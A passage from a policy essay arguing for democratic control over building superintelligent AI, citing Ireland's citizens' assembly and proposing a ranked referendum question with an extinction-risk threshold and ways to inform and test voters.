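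Politicians also have more to fear from ignoring a vote than from ignoring a poll. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, voted to ban data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. With superintelligence, voters could hold politicians accountable in this way only before a launch, for instance by making candidates say what risk they would allow and removing those who broke their word.

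A busy voter in a national referendum has little more reason to study the subject than someone answering a poll, because one vote almost never decides the result. Ireland dealt with this problem by having a small group of citizens examine the question before everyone voted. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens, chaired by a judge, spent several weekends studying the country's ban on abortion and recommended changing it. The government then held a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted for the change.

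### A fair question

A survey can ask people to imagine that scientists agree on the odds of extinction. A referendum is about the real world, where they do not agree, so its question has to be about a law. One version might be:

"Should the law allow companies to build AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks? Please rank these answers.

A. Yes, now, under existing safety laws.

B. Yes, but only after an independent authority finds that the total chance of this AI killing everyone is below 1 in 1,000.

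C. No, not for ten years. Then hold another vote.

D. No, unless a later referendum lifts the ban."

Option A is for people like Bostrom's heart patient, who may not have time to wait. Option D is for people who don't want to take the risk at all. An assembly could choose a different limit for option B, but voters should know that it may be many years before anyone can show that the risk is below any such limit. In that case, option B would work much like a ban.

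Before voting, people would need to see the range of expert estimates, who made them, and whether those experts own shares in AI companies. They would need to know what benefits to expect, who would receive them, and how many people might die during a delay. They should also know what China and other countries have agreed to do, and whether the law would affect the software they already use. Swiss voters receive an official booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, and a similar one could present this information.

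The organisers should test the question on a few hundred committed supporters of each option. If many supporters of a permanent ban choose option B by mistake, the organisers should reword the question.
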